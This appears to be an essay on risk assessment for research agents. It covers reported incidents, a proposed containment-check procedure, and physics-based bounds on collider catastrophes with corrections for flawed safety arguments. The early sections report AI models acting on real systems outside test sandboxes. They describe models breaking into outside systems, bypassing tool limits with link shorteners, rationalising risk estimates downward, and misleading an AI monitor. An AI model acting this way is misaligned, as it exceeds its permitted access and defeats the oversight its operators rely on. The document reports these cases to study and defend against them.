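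Mythos 5 also became less likely to recognize that its actions might affect real systems as the run went on. The researchers replayed the run, paused it at many points and asked the model whether they might. Soon after it had committed to its plan, it acknowledged this up to 88% of the time. By the time it published the software, it almost never did, even though it had seen far more evidence that the internet was real.

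In one exchange, Mythos 5 estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When the researchers asked why it was going ahead anyway, it lowered the estimate to 1 or 2%. A safety argument can't rely on a probability that falls when someone points out its implications. Even 1% is more than 3,000 times the limit that Compton reportedly set for the atomic bomb test, although far less was at stake here.

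Mythos 5 remained reckless even when it had better evidence that the internet was real. When the researchers edited the record to strengthen that evidence, the share of replays in which Mythos 5 said the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88% at one decision point. But it still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, much as before. Only an explicit statement that the server was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the software by the original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the software in 22% of replays.

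The other three models made different mistakes:

- **An unreleased research model** tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. Much later it recognised a real company's name, accepted that the system was real and stopped. In July, Anthropic had cited this as grounds for cautious optimism. But when the researchers replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.
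- **Claude Opus 4.7** recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission. When the researchers asked whether it was authorised, it said yes 75% of the time. When they asked who had authorised it, it conceded every time that nobody had.
- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** tried to quit when its task became impossible, but the quit command didn't work. It tried seven more times over the course of the run, and meanwhile broke into an outside system.

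Anthropic did not find a single cause, but one possibility it raises is that models do much of their training in simulated environments and so tend to assume a situation is simulated when they are unsure. That would be a serious problem for a research agent. AutoDNA, for example, runs its code in a simulation before running it on real machines, and an agent doing this has to know which one it is using.

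### How far the simulated results apply

To compare models, the researchers built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs, respectively.

Anthropic is rightly cautious about applying these figures to the real world. The newer models did severe harm only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The AI system that ran the test was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often similar conditions arise in ordinary use. The figures are a better guide to how the models compare, with Mythos 5 worse than its successors, than to how often any of them would do harm in a real laboratory.

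Another of Anthropic's tests is closer to what research agents do. It used tasks in software engineering, data engineering and machine learning that a model could not finish without probing or breaking out of its simulated sandbox, the isolated environment it was supposed to stay in. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. The problem therefore extends beyond security exercises, but training seems able to reduce it.

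### Cases without a false promise of isolation

The false statement about internet access does not explain everything, because the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had a similar incident in July 2026 in tests where agents were meant to have internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions and a model from OpenAI for the other two. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. The institute's technical paper, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, describes the attempts as unsuccessful and reports no known harm. It leaves open how far Mythos 5 recognised that the people were real.

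Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes milder cases. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server. It also worked around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its own web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the earlier incidents. According to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026), Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

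The link-shortening case did little damage, but it shows that limiting an agent's tools is a weak form of containment if the agent tries to get around the limits.

### A procedure for checking containment

These cases suggest a procedure with four parts. Most of the evidence comes from computer security, and nobody has tested the whole procedure on research agents.

**An agent should assume that an experiment's effects are real until somebody shows otherwise.** Suppose finishing the experiment is worth *B*, the harm if its effects get out is *H*, and the chance that they can get out is *r*. Going ahead makes sense only if *B* is greater than *r* × *H*. If *H* is 1,000 times *B*, even a 5% chance makes the expected loss 50 times the gain. Mistaking a simulation for reality usually wastes only some time.

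The wording of the agent's instructions can help. Anthropic now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because a prohibition still applies if somebody has left the connection open.

Any test of the barrier should use permitted means and be safe even if the barrier fails. Laboratory staff can check a steriliser by putting harmless, heat-resistant spores through it and seeing whether any survive. On a computer, an administrator can try to reach a harmless outside address from the agent's environment and confirm that the attempt fails. The administrator should do this check before every run, because settings change.

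An agent should not test the barrier that contains it without permission. The research model tried to find out whether the internet was real by using it, so its test sent requests to real outside systems. Anthropic recommends having models try to escape, but only under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. The people running the test should also instruct the model to stop and report if it gets out.

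An agent should give the evidence to someone who has no stake in finishing the task. The gap between 79% and 1% shows how much difference this can make. Even a fresh copy of the same model may help, since Mythos 5 went wrong because it was committed to the task, not because it lacked knowledge. A person or a different model would be better, because copies share blind spots.

The reviewer should see the raw outputs before the agent's explanation of them. When Anthropic tested an AI monitor on the Mythos 5 run, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because it accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. Human reviewers can also make mistakes, as when some Anthropic staff dismissed correct warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms.

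An agent should treat doubt as a reason to stop. It needs a working stop command and should be told that it may use it. When one research model was told that it could end a broken task without penalty, it quit in every replay within four turns of losing its target. Testers should also confirm beforehand that the task is possible, because agents that can't finish a task within its limits often look for a way around them.

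The timing of the check also matters. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. An agent running an eight-day experiment should therefore check containment at the start and again just before any step that could release something.

An agent that stops whenever it has doubts might never finish anything. Anthropic had this worry when it trained Mythos 5. Some early training exercises rewarded the model for accepting failure when a task was impossible, but Anthropic left them out of the final version, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy. Its employees also found the final version much more usable. Anthropic now calls leaving the exercises out a mistake and no longer thinks they contributed much to the laziness. This is one company's account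 of one model, but it suggests that an agent can learn to stop more often without becoming much less useful.

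## Bounding the probability from what nature has already tried

Containment cannot prevent some of the catastrophes scientists have worried about. If a particle collider made a substance that turned ordinary matter into more of itself, the substance would convert the laboratory walls too. Safety would depend on the substance being very unlikely to form, and someone would have to show this before the experiment, without any record of past accidents.

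Physicists can bound the probability that a collider causes a catastrophe because similar collisions happen in nature. A collider smashes particles together at nearly the speed of light. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been hitting planets, stars and occasionally each other for billions of years. If such collisions readily destroyed planets or stars, astronomers would have noticed.

### Vacuum decay

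In 1983 the astrophysicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees asked whether a collider could destroy the universe. Physicists think of the vacuum, or empty space, as having energy, and its present state may not be the one with the lowest energy. If a lower-energy state exists, a violent enough collision might create a tiny bubble of it. The bubble would expand at close to the speed of light, and inside it the particles that make up matter would have different properties.

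Hut and Rees could not tell whether the vacuum is stable, so they looked at what it had already withstood. *Vacuum Stability*, Hut's short summary of the work, reports that laboratory collisions barely exceeded 1 TeV (a trillion electronvolts), while cosmic rays have collided with each other at up to 100 million TeV. Many of those collisions happened near enough and long enough ago for a bubble to have reached us by now. None has, so colliders with a tiny fraction of that energy should be safe.

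The same argument works for other hazards, and it has four steps:

1. Find natural events that resemble the experiment, and count them.
2. Check that none of them caused the disaster, in places where people could tell.
3. Infer that the chance per event is at most about one divided by the count.
4. Multiply by the number of events in the experiment.

In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues applied these steps to the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which was built at Brookhaven National Laboratory to collide gold nuclei. They estimated that about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions between iron nuclei have taken place in the part of the universe that could have affected us. RHIC was expected to produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years. Dividing RHIC's collisions by the natural ones gives an upper bound of 2 × 10⁻³⁶ on the chance of triggering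 vacuum decay.

Gold is a closer match than iron, but it is about 100,000 times rarer in cosmic rays. Each collision needs two gold nuclei, so these collisions have been about ten billion times rarer than those between iron nuclei, which raises the bound to 2 × 10⁻²⁶. The bound is still so small that an error of many orders of magnitude would hardly matter.

More recent theory is also reassuring. Strumia (2023), in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, calculates that setting off the decay would take about 1,000 overlapping Higgs bosons (heavy, short-lived particles), which a single collision is extraordinarily unlikely to produce. Strumia also argues that the usual counts of natural collisions are probably far too low because they leave out collisions in the places where cosmic rays originate.

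### The rule of three

The rule of three, which gives a bound of about 3/*n* after *n* safe experiments, also works for natural events. For an experiment with *m* events, the bound on the total risk is about 3*m*/*n*.

The 3 comes from the choice of 95% confidence. If each event has a small probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, the chance that *n* events cause none is very close to e^(−*np*), which falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. Raising the confidence to 99.9% only increases the 3 to 6.9. The uncertainty in *n* nearly always matters more, since estimates of *n* can differ by a factor of a billion depending on which natural events people count.

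The Brookhaven figures use *m*/*n* without the 3. At that risk, we would expect one natural disaster to have happened already, but there would still be a 37% chance of having seen none. Tripling the figures gives upper bounds with 95% confidence.

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva is a good worked example, using figures from *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008). About 10¹⁷ proton collisions were expected in each of the LHC's two largest detectors over their planned lifetimes. More than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with enough energy to match those collisions have struck Earth since it formed, which is equivalent to about 100,000 complete LHC programmes.

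Jupiter's radius is about ten times Earth's, so its surface is about 100 times larger, and it has survived the equivalent of roughly ten million LHC programmes. With *n* equal to ten million and *m* equal to one, the rule of three puts the chance that an LHC programme would destroy a planet below about 3 in ten million. The Sun has been through the equivalent of about a billion programmes, and all the stars in the visible universe together about 10³¹. Counting them all would lower the bound to 3 × 10⁻³¹.

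This calculation assumes that a collision on Jupiter is as dangerous as the same collision in a laboratory, which might not be true for one of the proposed disasters.

### Five conditions for a strangelet disaster

Protons and neutrons consist of particles called up quarks and down quarks. There is also a heavier kind, the strange quark. Some physicists have speculated that matter made of all three might be more stable than ordinary matter. A small lump of it would be called a strangelet, and some people feared that a strangelet made at RHIC might convert the whole Earth into the same kind of matter.

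Kent lists five conditions for that to happen:

1. Stable strange matter exists.
2. There is a range of stable strangelets with negative electric charge.
3. RHIC's collisions can make negatively charged strangelets that last long enough to do harm.
4. A strangelet made this way survives the collisions that slow it down in the surrounding material.
5. It then absorbs one atomic nucleus after another, growing until it has consumed the Earth.

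The charge matters because nuclei are positive, so a negative strangelet would pull them in. A positive one would repel them and stay harmlessly in the collider wall like an unusual atom.

There are good theoretical reasons to doubt the first three conditions. Nobody has found any strange matter. Small lumps of it should be less stable than large ones, and the stable ones would almost certainly be positively charged. Strangelets would be cold and fragile, whereas the collisions are extremely hot, so physicists compare making one at RHIC to making an ice cube in a furnace. Jaffe and colleagues calculated, with deliberately generous assumptions, that a typical dangerous strangelet would appear about once in 10⁴⁶ collisions. Kent accepts that these arguments are generally regarded as convincing, but adds that if the first three conditions held, the last two would be plausible.

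Jaffe and colleagues based their case for safety mainly on theory, but the theory of strange matter is incomplete. A bound based on nature's record does not require a detailed understanding of how strangelets behave. It does require the natural collisions to be similar enough to those in the experiment, and the fourth condition is a problem here.

### Fast fragments and slow ones

When a moving car hits a parked one, the wreckage slides on down the road, but when two identical cars meet head-on at the same speed, most of it stays near the point of impact.

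When a cosmic ray strikes the Moon, the rock is standing still, so anything the collision makes keeps moving in the cosmic ray's direction at nearly the speed of light. RHIC's two beams have equal and opposite momentum, so something made when they collide could be almost at rest.

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, saw that this could undermine the argument from the Moon. They estimated that a strangelet moving at less than a tenth of the speed of light would have a fair chance of surviving a collision with a nucleus, while a much faster one would almost certainly break up. If strangelets formed only in the middle of a collision, those made on the Moon would all be moving fast enough to break up, but those made at RHIC could be slow enough to come to rest intact in a magnet or a concrete wall. The Moon's survival would then not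 show that RHIC was safe, however many collisions the Moon had undergone.

Earlier accelerator experiments have the same problem. One at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, had already recorded as many heavy collisions as RHIC would produce in 100 years. But its collisions had lower energy, and its beam hit a stationary target, so the products would have been moving fast too.

To get a bound that would hold in the worst case, Dar and colleagues assumed that strangelets would form only in the middle, even though they thought this completely contrary to expectation.

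### The bound from exploding stars

Natural collisions that resemble those in a collider happen in deep space, where two cosmic rays occasionally meet head-on with nearly equal energies. A slow strangelet from such a collision would come to rest in the thin gas between the stars. Some of that gas later collapses into new stars and would take the strangelet with it.

The calculation is short enough to follow. Let *p* be the chance that one collision makes a slow, dangerous strangelet.

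- Over ten billion years, these collisions would leave about 10⁻⁴¹ × *p* strangelets in each cubic centimetre of space.
- The gas for a star like the Sun comes from about 10⁵⁷ cubic centimetres, so each star would have about a 10¹⁶ × *p* chance of containing one.
- A strangelet would destroy its star in an explosion resembling a supernova. In a typical galaxy of 25 billion stars, there would be about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × *p* of these explosions a year.
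- Typical galaxies have fewer than five supernovae per thousand years, and astronomers would have noticed if half as many again had a completely different cause. So 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × *p* must be less than 0.0025, and *p* must be less than 10⁻¹⁹.

Multiplying the per-collision bound by RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions over ten years gives an upper bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸, or 2 in 100 million, on the probability of disaster. For a slower disaster that takes up to a billion years to consume the Earth, the bound is 2 in a million.

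Dar and colleagues then concluded that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, a mistake that a research agent could easily repeat. As Kent pointed out, their bound does not imply this. It allows an annual risk of up to 2 × 10⁻⁹, which over 500 million years gives an expected total of one disaster, so the bound is consistent with RHIC probably destroying the Earth in that time.

### The bounds from the Moon

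The Moon has no protective atmosphere and its surface contains a good deal of iron, so it has been a target for heavy-ion collisions for about five billion years. Jaffe and colleagues assumed that some strangelets would emerge slowly enough to survive on the Moon, but that survival there would be about a million times less likely than at RHIC. This is less pessimistic than the worst-case assumption about speed.

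They then calculated bounds for four kinds of lunar collision. "Gold" in the table includes all the heaviest nuclei, and the lower energy is that of an older Brookhaven accelerator.

| Collisions counted on the Moon | Number in 5 billion years | Ten-year bound for RHIC |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, lower energy | 10²⁸ | 2 in 100 billion |
| Gold on iron, lower energy | 10²³ | 2 in a million |
| Iron on iron, RHIC's energy | 2 × 10²² | 1 in 100,000 |
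| Gold on iron, RHIC's energy | 2 × 10¹⁷ | No useful bound |

In the third row, for example, dividing 2 × 10²² by a million leaves 2 × 10¹⁶ collisions that count. RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions are one hundred-thousandth of that.

These revised bounds are ten times tighter than those in the first version of the report. Whether any of them is small enough, with everyone's life at stake, is a separate question.

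The closest match to RHIC in the table gives no bound. Jaffe and colleagues preferred the first row because they thought that lower energies were more likely to produce strangelets and that iron was a reasonable substitute for gold. Both judgements are sensible, but they come from theory, so the strongest "empirical" bound in the table depends quite heavily on the theory it was meant to support.

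Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, played devil's advocate and looked for ways both sets of bounds could fail. The lunar bounds would all fail if only collisions between two gold-like nuclei made dangerous strangelets. The supernova bound would fail if strangelets typically lasted longer than a millionth of a second but less than a million years. They would then have time to stop in a concrete wall and start growing, but would decay in space long before they became part of a star.

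These loopholes differ, which is somewhat reassuring. The lunar bounds still apply to short-lived strangelets, because a strangelet made on the Moon would meet solid matter at once. And the supernova calculation already assumes that only the heaviest nuclei make strangelets. Both arguments would fail only if strangelets were short-lived and also had one of the unlikely properties that defeat the lunar argument. An agent that can find two natural records with different weaknesses should use both.

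Data from RHIC itself later supported some of the assumptions, but nobody could have had this evidence before the collider was running. According to Ellis and colleagues, RHIC later collided copper nuclei, which are close to iron, and the same simple model described the particles from both copper and gold. The particles' speeds were also spread at least as widely as the lunar argument required.

A bound also applies only to the machine it was calculated for. Dar and colleagues calculated that their safety margin would be about 50,000 times smaller for the LHC's heavy-ion experiment. Its beams have 30 times the energy, and cosmic rays rapidly become rarer as energy rises. They recommended further work before relying on that smaller margin.

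### Black holes and dead stars

The LHC raised a different worry, which was that it might make microscopic black holes. This would be possible if space has extra dimensions too small to notice and gravity becomes much stronger at very short distances, as in some theories.

The official safety argument changed more than once. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that physicists' assurances in 1999 turned out to be substantially mistaken. In 2003 a CERN group argued that any black holes would evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation, which nearly all physicists expect but nobody had observed. Physicists then asked what would happen if the black holes did not evaporate.

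Giddings and Mangano (2008) examined this risk in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* and ran into the same problem with speed. A black hole with an electric charge would slow down as it passed through matter. Earth could stop the lighter ones and the Sun could stop the rest, so the survival of both rules out a danger from charged black holes. But a fast, neutral black hole would pass straight through both, whereas a slow one from the LHC might stay inside Earth.

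They therefore needed something denser. A white dwarf is a dead star with about the mass of the Sun packed into the size of the Earth, and a neutron star is far denser still. Both could stop a neutral black hole. Their argument has three layers:

1. **In most of these theories, a black hole inside Earth would grow too slowly to matter.** It could do serious damage within the planet's natural lifetime only if gravity's extra strength extended beyond about 200 ångströms, roughly 100 times the width of an atom.
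2. **If gravity's extra strength did extend that far, white dwarfs would already have gone.** Cosmic rays would have made black holes on them, and in a typical case these would have grown about 19,000 times faster than in Earth. Astronomers know of white dwarfs more than a billion years old.
3. **Neutron stars would have gone too.** The only escape is for cosmic rays to consist mainly of heavy nuclei and for the neutrinos they should produce (particles that hardly interact with matter) to be missing or to behave strangely.

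These layers come on top of the reasons for thinking that stable, neutral black holes cannot exist in the first place.

Two features of this argument are worth copying. Wherever Giddings and Mangano were unsure, they assumed the fastest possible growth in Earth and the slowest possible growth in a dead star, so any errors would tend to overstate the danger. The first two layers also overlap. The first covers every case below about 200 ångströms and the second covers every case above about 15, so a moderate error in either would not leave a gap.

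They also counted only white dwarfs with weak magnetic fields. A strong field makes incoming cosmic rays lose energy, so a highly magnetic white dwarf might have survived because few energetic rays reached it. They listed eight weakly magnetic white dwarfs that were massive enough and old enough.

The second and third layers are not fully independent, since both rely on cosmic rays making black holes at roughly the calculated rate. The argument was also designed around the LHC. In *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider*, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) considered a machine with about seven times the LHC's energy. They had to recalculate how many black holes Earth would trap and what the dead stars could rule out, and they found that the earlier, simplified method would have undercounted the trapped black holes.

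### Only survivors can count

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, argue that many of the earlier bounds are falsely reassuring because nobody could have survived the Earth's destruction to report it. Suppose vacuum decay destroyed a typical region of space every 10,000 years. Any observers would still be living in a region that had been lucky so far, and would look back on a long history without disasters. We would therefore see that Earth had survived whether the risk was high or low.

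One correction is to count only objects whose destruction would have left us alive to notice, which is why the rule-of-three example used Jupiter instead of Earth. No planet from Mercury to Neptune has turned into a black hole or a ball of strange matter in 4.6 billion years, and many other stars are much older. The Moon is a more doubtful choice. Dar and colleagues thought that a runaway strangelet could destroy a planet in something like a supernova, and if that had happened to the Moon, it would probably have ended life on Earth. Their bound avoids the problem because it relies on distant stars.

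This correction does not work for vacuum decay. The bubble travels at close to the speed of light, so we could not see it destroy anything else before it destroyed us. Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of Earth's formation instead. If vacuum decay were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, because few regions would survive long enough to produce observers later. Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. They concluded from this, with 99.9% confidence, that such catastrophes happen in a given place less than about once in a billion years.

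Kent objected in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* that this reasoning fails for most disasters. If a planet is at risk only after it forms, early and late planets are equally likely to survive their first few billion years, so we can't infer the risk from the formation date. The argument works only for disasters that would also have prevented the planet from forming. Vacuum decay would do that, but a passing black hole probably would not. In an extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for finding loopholes and use the formation date mainly for vacuum decay.

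To get a figure for colliders, Tegmark and Bostrom assumed that natural collisions would trigger a disaster at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators, which lowers the figure from one in a billion per year to one in a trillion. Kent objected to that assumption too, because the Brookhaven report supports a factor of only about ten under its more cautious assumptions, which would give one in ten billion.

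The correction appeared after RHIC had been running for five years, too late to inform the decision to switch the collider on. RHIC's record added almost no evidence of safety, because five safe years give an upper bound of 3/5 per year on the probability of catastrophe, and only survivors could have reported them.

### When an agent can borrow the argument

A research agent can use nature's record if the natural trials match its experiment in every respect that affects the danger, if there are enough of them, and if a disaster would have left traces visible today. If only a fraction *s* of *n* natural trials match and would have left a visible trace, the upper bound on the probability of a disaster in *m* new trials is about 3*m*/(*s* × *n*). In the lunar calculation, *s* was about one in a million.

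Matching the experiment to natural events is the hardest part, because the agent has to know which features matter. The danger of a collision depends on how tightly its energy is concentrated. Jaffe and colleagues point out that if total energy were the measure, a batter hitting a fastball would be doing something more dangerous than any collider. Speed also matters, but it looked unimportant until somebody worked out what would happen to a strangelet after it formed.

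The comparison with nature also has to cover what people do with the experiment's products afterwards. A positively charged strangelet would be harmless on Earth, but Kent notes that it might start a runaway reaction inside the Sun. A spacecraft sent toward the Sun could carry one there, and spare parts from a particle detector are more likely than most objects to end up on a spacecraft.

An agent trying to finish its task can always make *n* larger by describing the experiment more loosely. It can change "gold collisions at this energy" to "heavy-ion collisions", and then to "collisions". In the lunar table, the count rises by a factor of 50 billion from the last row to the first, entirely because the match is looser. The agent should therefore start with the strictest description and calculate a bound for it. Each time it relaxes the description, it should explain why the difference cannot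 matter, and someone else should check the explanation.

### Engineered organisms

The argument works fairly well for one case in biology. Some species of bacteria regularly exchange DNA in the wild, so combinations of their DNA have had a very long time to arise naturally. The NIH guidelines exempt much laboratory work that combines DNA from such species.

The argument is much weaker for most engineered organisms. A terrible virus could be possible even if evolution has never made one. Viruses mutate in enormous numbers, but evolution mostly works through small changes, and every intermediate form has to survive. A designer can make many changes at once, or add a gene from a species the virus would never encounter. Even if *n* is huge for ordinary mutations, there may have been no natural trials of that particular combination, in which case the rule of three gives no bound.

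The argument from nature's record fails most clearly for mirror bacteria, because as far as anyone knows none has ever existed in nature. The failure is less obvious for the modified mousepox virus, because wild mousepox has infected a great many mice, but those infections did not test the change the Australian team made.

Nature's record on infectious disease also includes disasters. Viruses have jumped from animals to people many times, and some of those jumps led to pandemics. The rule of three doesn't apply here because it requires that no disasters have occurred. If an agent argues that its experiment merely repeats something viruses do in the wild, it may be describing a known way for pandemics to start. It then needs to estimate how often pandemics start that way.

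Past diseases also left poor traces. A disease that wiped out an animal species 100,000 years ago might have left no evidence, and everyone alive today descends from people who survived whatever diseases there were. Even a good record from that time would be a poor guide to a world with large cities and air travel. Tegmark and Bostrom say their bounds do not cover disasters that only new technology makes possible, and extinction by engineered microorganisms is one of their examples.

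### New software

Software has no natural trials, so an agent can only count past runs of other programs. Before November 1988, people had run a vast number of programs on the early internet without bringing much of it to a halt. Hardly any of those programs copied themselves from machine to machine, so their record could not be used to predict what the Morris worm would do.

Suppose an agent has run a training program 10,000 times without trouble, and now wants to run a version that can start copies of itself on other computers. The rule of three bounds the probability of trouble at 3 in 10,000 for another run of the original program, but it gives no bound for the new version, because the program could not copy itself in any of the earlier runs.

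A record with no reported harm may also mean that nobody was looking for it. Before Anthropic reviewed its 141,006 security test runs, someone could have counted them all as safe, but at least six were not. An agent that relies on past runs should be able to say who checked them and whether the check would have found the kind of harm the agent is trying to rule out.

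## Allowing for the chance that the safety argument is wrong

The bound of 2 in 100 million that Dar and colleagues calculated for RHIC depends on a long argument about cosmic rays, gas clouds and supernovae. If one step is wrong, the bound may be worthless, and careful people make mistakes far more often than 2 times in 100 million. Ord and colleagues worked out how much the chance of a mistake should add to a reported risk. When the reported risk is very small, that chance can account for nearly all of the real risk.

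### How one in a billion becomes one in a million

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A mean that the report's argument is sound. The report gives the probability of X *if* A is true. Anyone deciding whether to go ahead needs the probability of X whether or not A is true, which is

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

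The first term is very slightly less than the report's own figure. The second is the chance that the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it is.

In Ord and colleagues' example, the argument looks very solid, with only one chance in a thousand of a flaw. Even if there is a flaw, the catastrophe is unlikely, and they give it one chance in a thousand again. The total is then

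10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

This is just over one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so the total would still be about one in a million if the report's figure were one in a trillion, or even zero. A proof that something is impossible rules it out only if the proof is correct.

Alexander (2010) draws the same distinction in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, between the confidence an argument gives its conclusion and the lower confidence a reader should have in it, because the argument may be wrong.

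Correcting for the chance that the safety argument is wrong is worthwhile only when the reported probability is tiny and the stakes are enormous. If the reported risk is 10%, an extra one in a million makes no practical difference. An extra one-in-a-million chance of a house fire isn't worth anyone's time either. But the same extra chance of a billion deaths amounts to 1,000 expected deaths.

Ord and colleagues think even a solid scientific argument could have more than a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong. Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers in a large medical database. By one statistical estimate, the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if all journals' papers were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals. Most retractions came from honest mistakes, and many serious flaws never lead to a retraction. But physicists may make fewer errors than medical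 researchers, and a collider safety report gets far more attention than an ordinary paper.

### Errors of theory, model and calculation

To estimate P(A), Ord and colleagues ask three questions. Is the underlying theory good enough for the purpose? Is the model, which applies the theory to this particular case, good enough too? And are the calculations correct? For an asteroid that might hit the Earth, the theory is Newton's or Einstein's account of gravity. The model includes the asteroid's position, speed and mass, along with a decision about which other planets to include. The calculation turns all this into a probability of impact. The argument is sound only if it passes on all three counts:

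P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculations correct)

The best-known failure of a model is Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Marshall Islands in March 1954. The designers predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Fallout reached parts of the islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. The designers were experts who understood the relevant physics and knew the stakes were high, but their model left out the breakdown of lithium-7, one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb's fuel. That reaction turned out to supply most of the energy. Rechecking their arithmetic would not have revealed the omission.

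Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth shows how a theory can fail. In the nineteenth century he calculated from the planet's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, but it is more than 100 times older. Radioactive decay keeps the inside of the Earth warm, and nobody had discovered radioactivity yet, so Kelvin could not have found the mistake by checking his model more carefully.

Calculation errors are the most common kind, or at least the easiest to count. Ord and colleagues found no good statistics on them for risk assessments, so they used data from hospitals, where a wrong number can also be fatal. Across several studies, staff made an error in roughly 5% of the drug doses they gave, and got the amount wrong in 1 to 2%. Risk analysts have more time and are probably better at arithmetic, but they are unlikely to be thousands of times better. Ord and colleagues suggest one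 mistake per 1,000 simple calculations as a reasonable guess.

Computers remove some of these errors and add others. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Programmers took nine years to find a bug in Java's standard search routine because it appeared only with very long lists. A data-processing mistake reversed the handedness of several protein structures, and the researchers had to retract five prominent papers. An agent assessing mirror life could also get handedness backwards, and handedness is the property that matters most in that assessment.

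Each kind of error needs a different check. Repeating the sums can catch a calculation error. A model error is more likely to be found if somebody else builds a model without seeing the first one. The best protection against a theory error is evidence that does not depend much on the theory, such as the record of similar collisions in nature.

### What thirty small chances of error add up to

Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the supernova argument for RHIC's safety. If each step has a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.9999³⁰, or about 0.3%. The argument's upper bound on the risk from a year of running RHIC was 2 in a billion. The chance that the argument contains an error is therefore about 1.5 million times that bound.

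The 0.3% is the chance that the safety argument is wrong, and it has to be multiplied by P(X given not A) to find how much that possibility adds to the risk that RHIC would destroy the world. The result is less than 0.3%, because many errors would make no difference to the conclusion and some would have made the bound too cautious. Even so, "2 in a billion" was never a good description of what anyone knew, because it left out the chance that the argument was wrong.

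### Objections to the correction

More uncertainty does not always mean more risk. If an argument is wrong, the true probability could be lower than the reported one, and for an ordinary risk the two possibilities might balance. They can't balance when the reported figure is one in a billion. An error in one direction can lower the risk by one in a billion at most, while an error in the other can raise it by thousands of times as much. (The same reasoning works in reverse for a report that says disaster is almost certain.)

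Further independent arguments can make the doubt much smaller, but never zero, because each of them could be flawed too. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-1,000 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is one in a million. This is why layered arguments, such as the one about black holes and dead stars, are valuable.

Ord and colleagues accept that their method applies to their own paper. If there were a 90% chance that they are wrong and that people should take safety reports at face value, the risk in their example would be 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million. That is still 100 times the reported risk of 10⁻⁹, so even a reader who strongly doubts the method should not ignore it.

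P(X given not A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument is seriously flawed, is a more serious difficulty because nobody knows how to measure it. Ord and colleagues use the LHC as an illustration. If the limit is 1,000 expected deaths and the safety argument has a one-in-10,000 chance of a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given such a flaw must be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low.

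A physicist could reasonably disagree, because a flawed argument can have a true conclusion. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the collider bounds, the estimated risk was still tiny. If the supernova argument for RHIC failed, the lunar argument and the theoretical doubts about strange matter would remain, and P(X given not A) should reflect them. Someone who finds strangelets far-fetched could defend a value well below 0.15%. But they have to defend it, because omitting the second term from the formula amounts to setting it to zero.

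### An argument of forty steps

A research agent's safety argument can easily run to dozens of steps. The agent looks up what each material does, infers how the materials will interact, writes code to model the result, reads the output and draws a conclusion. The table shows the chance that such an argument contains at least one error, again assuming that errors are independent.

| Error rate per step | 10 steps | 40 steps | 100 steps |
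|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 4% | 10% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 33% | 63% |

If each step in a safety argument has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 40-step argument fails about a third of the time. Nobody has measured the real error rate per step for safety arguments, and it must vary a great deal. Steps that the agent can test by running something are probably much more reliable than steps where it judges what a result means.

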